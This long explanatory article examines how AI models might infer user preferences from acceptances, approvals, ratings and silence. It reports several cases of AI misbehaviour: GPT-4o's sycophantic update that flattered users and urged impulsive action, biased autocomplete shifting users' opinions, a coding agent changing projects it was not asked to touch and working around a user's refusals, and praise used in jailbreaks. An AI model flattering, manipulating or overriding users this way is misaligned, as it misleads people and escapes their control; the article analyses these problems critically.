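Estimates of this effect depend on how researchers treat the start of a household's record, because the first recorded purchase already reflects the household's tastes and earlier purchases. In the city of fixed tastes, 82% of people whose first recorded hotel was A would choose it again. An analyst who treated that first hotel as randomly assigned would wrongly attribute this to habit. Simonov, Dubé and colleagues (2019) studied this problem with simulations and shopping records in *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction*. They found that common shortcuts can bias the estimated effect of past purchases by a factor of as much as 2 to 2.5, even when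 the records are fairly long.

### Does choosing something make people like it more?

Psychologists have long argued that choosing an option can change how much people like it. In an experiment published in 1956, Jack Brehm had people rate a set of goods, choose between two of them and then rate them all again. People tended to rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected item lower. The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding inconsistent thoughts. On this account, a person who turns down something attractive feels this discomfort and reduces it by deciding that she never liked the rejected item much.

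Chen and Risen objected in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that this design would show such a shift even if nobody's tastes changed. Suppose someone rates an apple, a banana and a cherry equally, chooses the apple over the banana, and then chooses between the banana and the cherry. If she has slight preferences among them, there are six possible rankings. Her first choice makes the three with the banana above the apple unlikely. The banana ranks above the cherry in only one of the other three, so we should expect her to choose the banana about a third of the time.

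Egan, Santos and Bloom had run a similar test with four-year-olds, who chose the previously rejected option 37% of the time. They compared this with 50% and concluded that rejecting an option had made the children like it less. But 37% is close to what we would expect from children whose tastes hadn't changed.

The same problem affects Brehm's design. Suppose people rank 15 art prints and then choose between the prints they ranked 7th and 9th, which are two places apart. Rankings are imperfect measures of taste, so some people who ranked a print 9th actually like it better than the one they ranked 7th. If tastes are fixed and the errors average out, the gap should average two places again when people re-rank the prints:

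P(choose 7th) × average gap for those who choose it + P(choose 9th) × average gap for those who choose it = 2

Here the gap is how far the print originally ranked 7th is ahead of the other. People who choose that print probably like it more, so their average gap should be above two, and the average for people who choose the other print must then be below two. In both groups, the chosen print has risen relative to the rejected one, which Brehm's design counts as a change in preference.

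Chen and Risen had 80 students rank 15 art prints twice. Half of them chose between the prints they had ranked 7th and 9th before ranking again, and the others chose after the second ranking. In the first group, the chosen print gained 2.20 places on the rejected one between rankings. In the second group, the print they would later choose gained 1.75 places. The choice couldn't have caused the second group's gain, because they made it after both rankings.

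The students who chose afterwards also show how the illusion arises. The 7th print gained 1.14 places on the 9th among the 29 students who later chose it, while the 9th gained 3.36 places on the 7th among the 11 who later chose that one. Across all 40 students, these changes almost cancelled out, and the average gap between the two prints narrowed by only a tenth of a place.

The results of a second experiment were more consistent with a real effect. Chen and Risen told 100 students that they would definitely get the print they chose. The chosen print gained 1.94 places among those who chose before the second ranking and 0.94 among those who chose after it. If the difference is real, choosing caused about half of the 1.94-place gain, but a difference this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

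Alós-Ferrer and Shi later showed in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* that Chen and Risen's general theorem is incorrect as stated, though part of it can be rescued. The experiments don't depend on the theorem, and they show directly that the usual design can find a shift before anyone has chosen.

### What better experiments found

Researchers have since used designs that avoid this problem, and the evidence suggests that choosing does have some effect on preferences. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman combined the results of such experiments in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* and concluded that choosing something changes how much people prefer it.

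One way to avoid the problem is to mislead people about what they chose. Johansson et al. (2013) studied choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that an experimenter has swapped the option they picked for the one they rejected. Their results suggested that a choice people only believe they made can affect their later preferences. Fixed tastes can't easily explain this, because people had actually chosen the other option.

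The effect may also last. In a study described in PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make*, people rated holiday destinations, chose between similar ones, and rated them again immediately and three years later. Both times, they gave higher ratings to destinations they had chosen themselves, but not to those a computer had told them to choose. That comparison doesn't by itself rule out Chen and Risen's objection, because a computer's choice carries no information about what the person already liked.

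Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, criticised much of the earlier evidence for using hypothetical options and ratings instead of real choices. They tested whether choosing something affects later choices even when the first choice involves no difficult trade-off. One of their lotteries gave a 32% chance of winning £4.70 and otherwise paid £1.50. The researchers randomly assigned participants to first compare lotteries like this with either obviously worse ones, which led them to choose the original lotteries, or obviously better ones, which led them to reject them. They paid participants for one of their choices.

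Participants then chose between the original lotteries and new ones that were neither obviously better nor obviously worse. Among the 586 people who had never picked an obviously worse lottery, those who had earlier chosen the originals picked them 6.05 times out of 8 on average, compared with 6.02 for those who had earlier rejected them. The experiment was large enough to have a good chance of detecting even a small effect.

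This is strong evidence that just choosing a clearly described option doesn't make people much more likely to choose it again. It doesn't rule out an effect of cognitive dissonance, because nobody had to give up anything attractive in the first round. A traveller who struggles to choose between two hotels may like the chosen one more afterwards, while one who books the only hotel with a vacancy has little to rationalise. Alós-Ferrer and Granic also report that an earlier review found a small average effect in psychology experiments, 0.26 standard deviations. An assistant therefore shouldn't assume that a first acceptance has changed the user's tastes much.

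### Consistent answers from an arbitrary start

People can also give a series of consistent answers that all depend on an arbitrary starting value. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. They asked each student whether they would buy each product at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then the most they would pay for it. Students could end up having to buy a product based on their answers.

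The 20% of students with the highest numbers offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while the 20% with the lowest offered $16. But more than 95% of students valued the keyboard more than a trackball. They seemed to know which product they liked better without knowing how much either was worth to them.

Ariely and colleagues suggest that people often begin with a range of acceptable prices. Suppose a shopper might pay anything from $5 to $30 for an average wine and from $10 to $50 for a rare one. If someone asks whether she would pay $25 for the average bottle, she might say yes or no. If she says yes, she will want to value the rare bottle at more than $25. Her later answers are consistent with the first because she remembers it, even though she had no exact values to begin with.

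In another experiment, students heard three unpleasant sounds and stated the lowest payment they would accept to hear each one again. Before answering, they considered a suggested payment. The suggestions rose from 10 to 50 to 90 cents for one group and fell from 90 to 50 to 10 cents for the other. By the third sound, both groups had seen the same three amounts, but the first amount still had more influence than the most recent one. For that sound, the group that started at 90 cents asked for 63 cents on average, compared with 45 cents for the group that started at 10.

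Experience didn't remove the effect either. Other students priced the same sound nine times, at different lengths. Those who started with a suggested price of 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, while those who started with 10 cents asked for about 40. Both groups asked for more to hear longer sounds, but their prices didn't converge.

Researchers dispute how large these effects usually are. Alós-Ferrer and Granic cite later work by Fudenberg and colleagues (2012) and by Maniadis and colleagues (2014) as evidence against the effects, so the gap between $16 and $56 may not be typical. But the price standards of van Baal's shoppers also moved with the offers they happened to see, so a standard could plausibly depend on where a search begins.

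If so, an assistant should be more confident about how a user ranks options than about how much she is willing to pay. Suppose the first hotel it showed her cost 140 euros, and she has since accepted ten hotels at about that price. All ten bookings may depend on that arbitrary first price. Her preference for quiet rooms over central ones at the same price is less likely to depend on it. In a further experiment with the sounds, the starting number affected how much money students wanted for listening, but not where they ranked the sound among annoyances such as missing a bus or dropping an ice cream.

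### When an AI suggests what to write

Accepting a suggested sentence differs from choosing a print because it may lead the user to express an opinion she didn't have before. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) studied this with GPT-3, an early large language model, in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, a larger study led by Sterling Williams-Ceci and Mor Naaman, reports two experiments with 2,582 people. Participants wrote about social issues while an AI assistant offered autocomplete suggestions that favoured one side. In a survey afterwards, their attitudes had moved towards the AI's position.

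The issues included standardised testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Scientific American reports that participants mostly didn't notice that the suggestions were biased or that their own views had changed, and that warning them didn't prevent the shift. The suggestions influenced participants more than reading pre-written arguments did, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*. The researchers' explanation is that people partly write the biased view themselves, which can change what they believe.

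These experiments tested the effect of seeing suggestions, not of accepting them. Comparing people who used many suggestions with people who used few wouldn't isolate the effect of accepting, because those who used many may have already agreed with the AI. Chen and Risen found the same problem in Brehm's design. A survey taken right after the task can't show whether the new attitude would last for months.

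This may be partly because suggestions change how people come up with ideas. *Reactive Writers* (2026), which draws on logs of 1,291 writing sessions, finds that people using an opinionated assistant shift from recalling their own ideas to evaluating and elaborating on the AI's. A writer might agree with a suggested argument but never think of the one she would have made without it. The final text then shows which of the AI's ideas she found acceptable, but not which ideas mattered most to her.

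People may also leave AI text unedited even when it is meant to express their own opinions. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 UK adults gave their views on political propositions as a rating, bullet points or a paragraph. An AI model turned each response into a new paragraph, and the researchers asked the writers to edit it until it reflected their opinion. They edited only 23% of the paragraphs, mostly in minor ways. Some of the unedited paragraphs may have been accurate, and others may have contained small distortions that the writers let pass. If an assistant stores the unedited text as the user's opinion and uses it to write the next draft, the user may see the same distortion again and find it more familiar.

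### Does a repeated correction show a lasting preference?

A user who corrects an assistant gives it more information than one who accepts a draft, but the correction may apply only to the task at hand. Someone who asks for a shorter email to her manager may want a long report the next day. *UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes looking for changes that recur across conversations. The method compares a language model's internal state during its first answer with its state after the user asks for changes. It averages these differences over many conversations and uses the result to adjust answers on new topics.

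In tests with 40 simulated users, an AI judge playing each user preferred the adjusted answers. The best version's rating implies it would beat the unadjusted model in about four of five comparisons. This is evidence that repeated corrections can reveal something that carries over to new topics, at least for simulated users.

But each simulated user had a fixed profile, so the tests couldn't show how well the method would track a person whose tastes change. They also couldn't show whether a real user had come to want short answers because an assistant kept giving them. A user who asks for brevity in ten conversations may have a lasting preference for it or have adapted to an assistant whose long answers are usually padded. If the long answers improved, only the user with the lasting preference would still want them shorter.

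## What do approvals of AI suggestions show about users' preferences?

GitHub Copilot suggests code while a programmer types, and the programmer presses a key to accept a suggestion. In early 2022, users accepted more than 312 suggestions a day on average, according to *Measuring GitHub Copilot's Impact on Productivity*. An assistant that learned from these acceptances would have plenty of data, but each acceptance might reflect only a second's thought.

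### Code that programmers accept and code that they keep

GitHub originally tried to maximise Copilot's acceptance rate, the share of displayed suggestions that programmers accept. It wrote in *The road to better completions* (October 2025) that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. A programmer will usually accept a closing bracket, but it saves only one keystroke. GitHub now also counts the accepted characters that stay in the code.

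Suppose one version of the software shows 100 suggestions of 10 characters each, and programmers accept 40. Another version shows 100 suggestions of 80 characters each, and programmers accept 25 but later delete half of that code. The version with short suggestions has a higher acceptance rate, 40% compared with 25%, but it adds at most 400 characters that programmers keep, while the other adds 1,000.

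A programmer may accept a suggestion at a glance, run the code, find a bug and delete the suggestion. Her acceptance still counts as a success, but the deleted characters don't count as retained, so retention comes a little closer than acceptance to measuring endorsement.

Accepted code stays in the file unless someone removes it, so keeping it is the default. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers, half of whom agreed that they sometimes approved AI-written code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Such code may stay in a project for years without anyone endorsing it.

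Counting the characters that users keep can also favour long suggestions. When GitHub began training Copilot with rewards and penalties, an early version wrote overlong completions with too many comments, the notes that programmers leave for human readers. GitHub then penalised unnecessary comments. GitHub doesn't say that counting retained characters caused the problem, but that measure could easily reward unnecessary comments, because comments don't affect how a program runs and programmers have little reason to delete unwanted ones.

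A suggestion that a user deletes or rewrites may still have been useful. *Measuring GitHub Copilot's Impact on Productivity* compares 2,047 users' answers about their productivity with records of their Copilot use, including whether accepted code was still there up to ten minutes later. Users who accepted a larger share of suggestions tended to feel more productive, with a correlation of 0.24. No measure of whether they kept the code predicted this feeling as well. The researchers suggest that a programmer may find a suggestion useful as a template even if she changes most of it.

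A correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation between users. It also comes from comparing people who used the same software, so it doesn't show that GitHub could make them more productive by raising the acceptance rate. If GitHub raised the rate by suggesting more closing brackets, the correlation might well disappear.

The acceptance rate can also change when the software stays the same. US users accepted 21.2% of suggestions during working hours, about 23% outside working hours on weekdays and 23.5% at weekends. They may have been writing different code at weekends or checking suggestions less carefully.

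Showing fewer suggestions can raise the acceptance rate too. In late 2025, GitHub reported on another Copilot feature, which suggests edits to existing code. The May release showed 18.8% fewer suggestions than the previous version, and the acceptance rate rose by 23.2%. If both figures are relative changes, users accepted almost exactly as many suggestions as before. They probably liked the change, since some had complained of too many suggestions, but the higher rate doesn't mean they found more suggestions worth accepting.

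### Approving commands and rejecting plans

A programmer can ignore a Copilot suggestion and keep typing, but a coding agent, which carries out whole tasks by editing files and running commands, often has to wait for her to approve its next action. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users of its agent Claude Code approve 97% of these permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval.

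The approval rates alone can't show that many users click through prompts by reflex, though Anthropic thinks the high rate suggests this. Users who read everything carefully would produce the same figures if 97% of commands were harmless and 39% of plans misunderstood the task. Anthropic accepts that most of the commands are probably safe and routine.

People may read plans more closely, because a plan describes the work in ordinary language and correcting it early can save an hour of wasted effort. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they stepped in while an agent was working, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% said it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

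Someone who checks code carefully may still approve commands without much thought. Among developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all AI-written code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. This difference could easily be due to chance. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. These figures are self-reported, and approving a familiar, low-risk command without studying it can be sensible.

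For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission prompts and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the detailed questions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee, describing a deadline three hours away, said, "I'm not going to read anything." An approval given under that deadline mainly shows that the interviewee wanted to finish.

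Even users who carefully approve an agent's access may not want everything the agent does with it. Another interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it also changed others, which the interviewee had not wanted.

### A dangerous command among the prompts

Researchers can test whether people notice what they are approving by including a request that nobody should approve. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

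About 17% of testers who saw a dangerous command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who saw one after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. But we would expect the same difference if repetition makes people less attentive, and even 17% is a low refusal rate.

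The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than most programmers do. They may have assumed, correctly, that approving a command would do no harm. The refusal rate could be quite different for people protecting their own work. Anthropic was also studying its own product. It published the results when it announced that an automated check would replace most prompts by default, and poor human review helps to justify that change. Even so, the study is good evidence that people can approve a command without considering whether they want its effects.

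People reviewed requests much more carefully in a study by Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The participants, who did not work in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. One group of 34 had to approve or refuse 18 actions, each described in plain language. The assigned tasks required 11 of these, and the other seven went beyond the tasks. Participants approved 94% of the required actions but only 40% of the unrequested ones.

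Users may want an action they didn't request. Nobody had asked the assistant to call the airport to confirm the flight, but 88% of participants approved the call. Only 21% approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling. The participants seem to have considered what each action would do.

The rule we used earlier to update on silence also applies to approvals. Suppose an assistant is 70% sure that a user wants an action. If she approves 97% of the commands she wants and 95% of those she doesn't, her approval leaves the estimate at about 70%. The 95% is the testers' approval rate for the dangerous command late in a session. If we instead use Yan's figures, and count the required actions as wanted and the others as unwanted, approval raises the estimate to about 84%.

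A refusal can be informative even from a user who rarely refuses. If she refuses 3% of the commands she wants and 13.6% of those she doesn't, one refusal lowers the estimated probability that she wants the command from 70% to about 34%. But the assistant may still not know what she objects to. If she refuses to let it read a password file, she may be objecting to that one action or to any solution that needs her password. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests, after which the agent stopped asking and carried on in another way. The practitioner felt that it had worked around the refusals.

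### Praise and complaints in chat logs

Chatbot users often give feedback without being asked. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examines this feedback in two collections of conversations. LMSYS comes from a website where people compare chatbots, and WildChat comes from people who used a free chatbot in return for sharing their logs. The researchers labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. They counted praise as positive feedback. Negative feedback included rephrasing a request, pointing out a mistake and asking for missing information.

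Praise was rare, and complaints were common in later messages. In the WildChat sample, 30 of 34 second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. Dissatisfied users have more reason to write again than satisfied ones, so long conversations probably contain more than their share of complaints, and these counts don't show that chatbots nearly always disappoint people. The LMSYS sample also consisted of conversations in which earlier researchers had found feedback.

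Some praise had little to do with the quality of the answer. In the LMSYS data, many requests that led to praise were attempts at jailbreaking (getting a chatbot to ignore its safety rules). Users praised the chatbot to encourage it to continue with harmful tasks. Software that treated all praise as a sign of a good answer would learn to give more of these harmful answers.

Complaints seem more useful because users often say what was wrong. To test this, Liu and colleagues had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrite answers that had drawn complaints. It wrote one set from the original request alone and another from the request and the complaint. The researchers then trained two smaller models, Vicuna and Mistral, on each set. The table shows the results for WildChat, where higher scores are better.

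| Test | Model | Trained on answers written from the request alone | Trained on answers that used the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Vicuna | 6.38 | 6.86 |
| MT-Bench | Mistral | 5.77 | 6.32 |
| WildBench | Vicuna | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildBench | Mistral | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints improved results on MT-Bench, which has short questions, but worsened them on WildBench, where requests are longer and more complex. Liu and colleagues suggest that complaints may help only with easier tasks. They also point out that WildBench requests tend to state clearly what the user wants, and a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow such requests less closely.

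Mislabelled feedback may also have contributed. Liu and colleagues used a language model to find complaints in the many conversations they needed for training. When they tested it on conversations they had labelled themselves, it found only about 36% of the messages containing feedback, and about 40% of the messages it flagged contained none. Some of the training answers may therefore have responded to complaints that users had not made.

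### The ChatGPT update that users liked

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, sycophantic. It began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

In training this version, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It considers these ratings often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the ratings probably amplified the model's sycophancy. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and its early assessment was that these changes and the new reward had together weakened the main reward, which had been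 limiting sycophancy.

User approval also led OpenAI to release the update. The small number of users who tried it beforehand seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. It later called this the wrong decision. In its first statement, excerpted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, in a comment quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*.

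In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with ratings of Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that could leave them with false beliefs, or in which they handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to the chatbot.

Ratings were below average, however, when there were signs that users had already acted against their own values. For example, some people sent a message Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers could detect this only when users recognised the harm in the same conversation, so we would expect them to rate those conversations low. But a user who gives a thumbs-up before sending such a message may never go back to change the rating.

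### When did approval carry information?

The cases differ in how hard it was to review a request, how many requests people faced and what it cost them to refuse.

| What people approved | Effort of reviewing | Number of requests | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot suggestions | Reading a little code | Often hundreds a day | None, because the programmer can keep typing |
| Claude Code commands | Working out what a command will do | Dozens or hundreds a day | The agent must stop or find another way |
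| Claude Code plans | Reading a description of the work | Probably far fewer, since a plan can cover many actions | Explaining what to change and waiting for a new plan |
| Actions in Yan's study | Reading a plain-language description | 18 | One click |
| Chatbot answers | Checking whether an answer is true and useful | As many as the user chooses to rate | None |

Approvals of Claude Code commands seem to have been the least informative about users' preferences. The commands can be hard to understand, there are many of them, and refusing one delays work that the user wants done. She therefore has good reasons to approve a command whether or not she has read it.

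Copilot users also make hundreds of decisions a day, but they can turn down a suggestion by doing nothing. In the 2022 study they accepted only 27% of suggestions, so an acceptance is some evidence that the programmer preferred that suggestion to typing the code herself. It doesn't show that she preferred it to other code Copilot could have suggested, because she never saw any.

People refused many of Claude Code's plans and many of the unrequested actions in Yan's study. In both cases they probably had fewer requests and could understand them more easily, but it's hard to say which mattered more. In another of Yan's groups, automated review reduced prompts from 18 to 10, but participants still approved 46% of the unrequested actions. This suggests that fewer prompts don't always lead to more refusals, though 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

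People may also review actions more carefully when they have something concrete to check. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs, which show what has changed in the code, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without close review. But careful developers may simply be more likely both to inspect diffs and to review actions closely.

Thumbs-up ratings were misleading for a different reason. They probably do show what the raters liked, since nobody has to rate an answer and a thumbs-down takes no effort. But people can like an answer before they find out that it was wrong or that following it was a mistake. Paying closer attention when rating wouldn't always help, because they may find this out only later.

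Collecting more approvals from the same person doesn't necessarily help either. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may come from habit, tiredness or a deadline. If a programmer has approved the same harmless command 50 times but would have clicked "allow" on anything, we learn no more about what she wants from the fiftieth approval than from the first.

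## How can an assistant learn from acceptance and silence?

To learn anything from 50 approvals or 50 silences, an assistant needs a model of how people's preferences lead to their behaviour. Researchers call inferring preferences from behaviour "reward learning" because the software estimates a reward, a number that works like the utility u(x). Most of them use a model in which people tend to pick what they want most but sometimes make mistakes, and big mistakes are rarer than small ones.

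In this model, the probability that a person chooses option x from a set C is proportional to exp(βu(x)):

P(x chosen from C) = exp(βu(x)) / the sum of exp(βu(y)) over every y in C

Here β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. The three hotels from earlier are worth 90 (the Station), 80 (the Park) and 40 (the Airport). If β is 0, the traveller books at random. If β is 0.1, she books the Station 73% of the time, the Park 27% and the Airport about 0.5%. If β is 0.5, she books the Station more than 99% of the time. An assistant uses the formula in reverse to find the utilities that make her actual bookings most likely.

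Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, justify this exponential model as a description of satisficing in a looser sense than Simon's. They assume only that a person's average result falls short of the best by some amount. Suppose a traveller takes the first hotel worth at least 70 from a shuffled list. She books the Station half the time, the Park half the time and the Airport never, for an average of 85. In the model, someone with the same average books the Station 63% of the time, the Park 34% and the Airport 3%. The model also leaves out the order in which she reads the list, so the assistant can still mistake the effect of a hotel's position for a preference.

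### Doing nothing as a choice

Jeon and colleagues' main proposal is to treat any behaviour as a choice from a set of options, even if nobody listed them. The learner has to specify what else the person could have done and what each option would have led to. For example, someone watching a robot can switch it off, which leaves it where it is, or do nothing, which lets it carry on. If she switches it off, she reveals that she prefers the robot to stop.

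The traveller who got the message about breakfast could reply "no" or say nothing. Suppose breakfast costs 15 euros and is worth either 25 or 5 euros to her, with equal probability. If β is 0.2 per euro, she stays silent 88% of the time if it is worth 25 and 12% of the time if it is worth 5. Her silence therefore raises the probability that she wants breakfast from 50% to 88%.

That calculation assumes that replying takes no effort, but Jeon and colleagues point out that the model can include a person's effort. If objecting is as unpleasant for her as losing 15 euros, she stays silent 73% of the time even when breakfast is worth only 5 euros to her, and her silence raises the probability to just 58%. If she never opened the message, silence was her only option, and the probability should stay at 50%. The assistant's conclusion depends heavily on which situation it assumes she was in.

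When a user can respond in several ways, the type of response she chooses is also evidence of what she wants. In one of Jeon and colleagues' simulations, a person could stop a robot or push it onto another path. When every alternative path ran through lava, stopping the robot was strong evidence that she wanted to avoid lava, but only if the robot took into account that she could have pushed it instead. The same reasoning misled the robot when simulated people picked a type of feedback at random. An assistant could make a similar mistake by assuming that an unhappy user would have complained, when she never thinks about complaining.

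### Three hotels or forty?

Suppose a traveller reads the first three hotels on a list of 40 and books the third. All three are on a noisy street. Half of the 40 hotels are quiet, and the hotels are otherwise equally good. The assistant assigns a 50% probability to her caring about quiet. If she does, a quiet hotel is worth 2 more to her than a noisy one. The parameter β is 1.

If the assistant knows that she read only three hotel listings, it learns nothing from her booking about whether she cares about quiet. All three hotels are noisy, so she would book the third with probability 1/3 either way.

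If the assistant assumes that she compared all 40 hotels, the booking looks like evidence that she doesn't care about quiet. Someone who didn't care would book this hotel with probability 1/40, but someone who did would book it with probability about 1/168, because the 20 quiet hotels would be much more attractive. The assistant therefore lowers the probability that she cares from 50% to 19%. After three trips with the same kind of list, the probability falls to about 1%, although she has never seen a quiet hotel.

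The same mistake can also make the assistant learn too little. If exactly one of the three hotels she read about is quiet and she books it, the probability that she cares about quiet should rise to 70%. An assistant that assumes she compared all 40 hotels raises it to only 64%, because under that assumption she had 19 other quiet hotels to choose from.

### Which mistakes about the options do most harm?

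Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give a similar example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts because she notices only their flashy packaging. A robot that assumes she also considered the cheaper, larger packet concludes that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

They tested such mistakes in simulations where a robot had to cross a grid containing lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best path among those she had considered, and the robot inferred her preferences while assuming she had considered a different set. The table shows how much worse the robot then did, on average, than if it had known the right set, on a scale where reaching the goal was worth 2.

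| Set the robot assumed | Had the person considered the best option? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Only some of what she considered | Yes | 0.04 |
| Everything she considered and more | Yes | −0.04 |
| Everything she considered and more | No | 0.23 |
| Some of what she considered, plus other options | Yes | −0.001 |
| Some of what she considered, plus other options | No | 2.06 |

A negative loss means the wrong assumption happened to help. Assuming that the traveller compared 40 hotels when she read only three is the kind of mistake shown in the second or third row, depending on whether the three included the best hotel.

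The last row is much worse because the person's choice can be the worst option in the set the robot assumes. Suppose the traveller compares three bad hotels and books the least bad, and the other two then sell out. An assistant that looks at the list later may assume she chose from the 38 hotels still available. If hers is the noisiest and most expensive of those, the assistant will infer that she likes noise and high prices. When the assumed set includes the hotels she rejected, it contains at least some options worse than her choice.

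Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest that a learner in doubt should assume a larger set. The evidence for this is limited. There were only 24 trials of each kind, the median loss was zero in every row, and a few large losses, including one of almost 25, account for much of the average in the last row. The researchers also chose the sets at random, whereas the hotels people don't reach on a real list often have something in common, as the quiet hotels did above.

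Another of their simulations shows how a larger set can do harm. The simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, but the robot assumed that she had also considered and rejected a path that avoided the lava without reaching the goal. This one extra option led to a loss of 0.67.

### Does it help to know how people fall short?

People also depart from the exponential model in ways other than limited search. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness, excessive optimism and loss aversion. They compared learners that modelled the bias with learners that used the exponential model. When a person had a systematic bias, using the exponential model could give worse results than ignoring her behaviour and keeping the original guess about her preferences.

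Modeling the right type of bias often helped a lot, even when the learner used the wrong strength. A learner that modeled a short-sighted person as short-sighted, but with the wrong formula, still did better than one that used the exponential model.

Biased behaviour could reveal more than rational behaviour. In a driving simulation, the learner had to tell apart four possible preferences. Drivers who planned far ahead merged into the same gap whatever their preferences, so the learner found out almost nothing. Among short-sighted drivers, those who wanted to go fast tried to overtake, while the others merged. Watching the short-sighted drivers gave the learner about as much information as ruling out two of the four preferences.

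Satisficing could be informative in a similar way, though Chan and colleagues did not test it. A traveller might read a list of hotels from the top and book the first one worth at least 70 to her. If the assistant knows this and she books the third, it can infer that the third is worth at least 70 to her and the first two are worth less. If she had compared all three before booking the third, it could infer only that she likes the third best.

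No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters how much small errors in the model distort the inferred preferences. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that in the worst case even a tiny error can badly mislead the learner. But they also show that if behaviour responds smoothly enough to preferences, the error in the inferred preferences grows at most in proportion to the model's average error. Roughly, there must be a single best-fitting set of preferences, and the fit must get steadily worse as the learner moves away from it. Their tests with simulated and real people mostly supported this more hopeful result.

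A strict satisficer doesn't meet this condition. Once a hotel is worth 70 to her, raising its value to 80 or 99 doesn't change her bookings, so all these values fit them equally well. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, also criticise the condition as hard to interpret and object to how Hong and colleagues measure errors in preferences. They use a measure based on whether two sets of preferences rank courses of action in the same order, and find that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred preferences.

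### Can the assistant learn people's mistakes by watching?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an assistant can't learn both a user's preferences and her typical mistakes from her behaviour alone, however long the record. They describe a person as a combination of her preferences and a planner, which turns those preferences into actions, mistakes included. Any preferences can explain any behaviour if the planner is strange enough.

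For a traveller who keeps booking the third hotel on the list, the possible explanations include:

- She wants exactly what she books and never makes a mistake.
- She has no preferences and just books whatever is third.
- She wants the opposite of what she books and gets it wrong every time.
- She likes quiet, central hotels and stops at the first one that is good enough.

With a suitably defined planner for each, all four explanations predict the same bookings. More data wouldn't distinguish them, because their predictions match even if the assistant already knows what she would do in every situation. But the explanations imply different actions for the assistant. If it searches all 40 hotels for her, it should look for the worst one under the third explanation and a quiet, central one under the fourth.

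Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when theories fit equally well, doesn't help here. The first three explanations need little more than a description of what she does. The sensible one is more complicated because it has to specify both her tastes and the particular ways she fails to satisfy them. Reversing both her preferences and her planner also gives an opposite explanation that is about as simple as the sensible one. This part of the argument is less formal because an explanation's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it.

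Inferring preferences is still possible despite this result, but it requires some assumptions from outside the data. Caplin and colleagues could identify mistakes in their student experiment because they assumed that students prefer more money to less. An assistant similarly needs some assumption about what counts as a mistake, which it can't get from a record of clicks.

### Learning from answers that nobody copied

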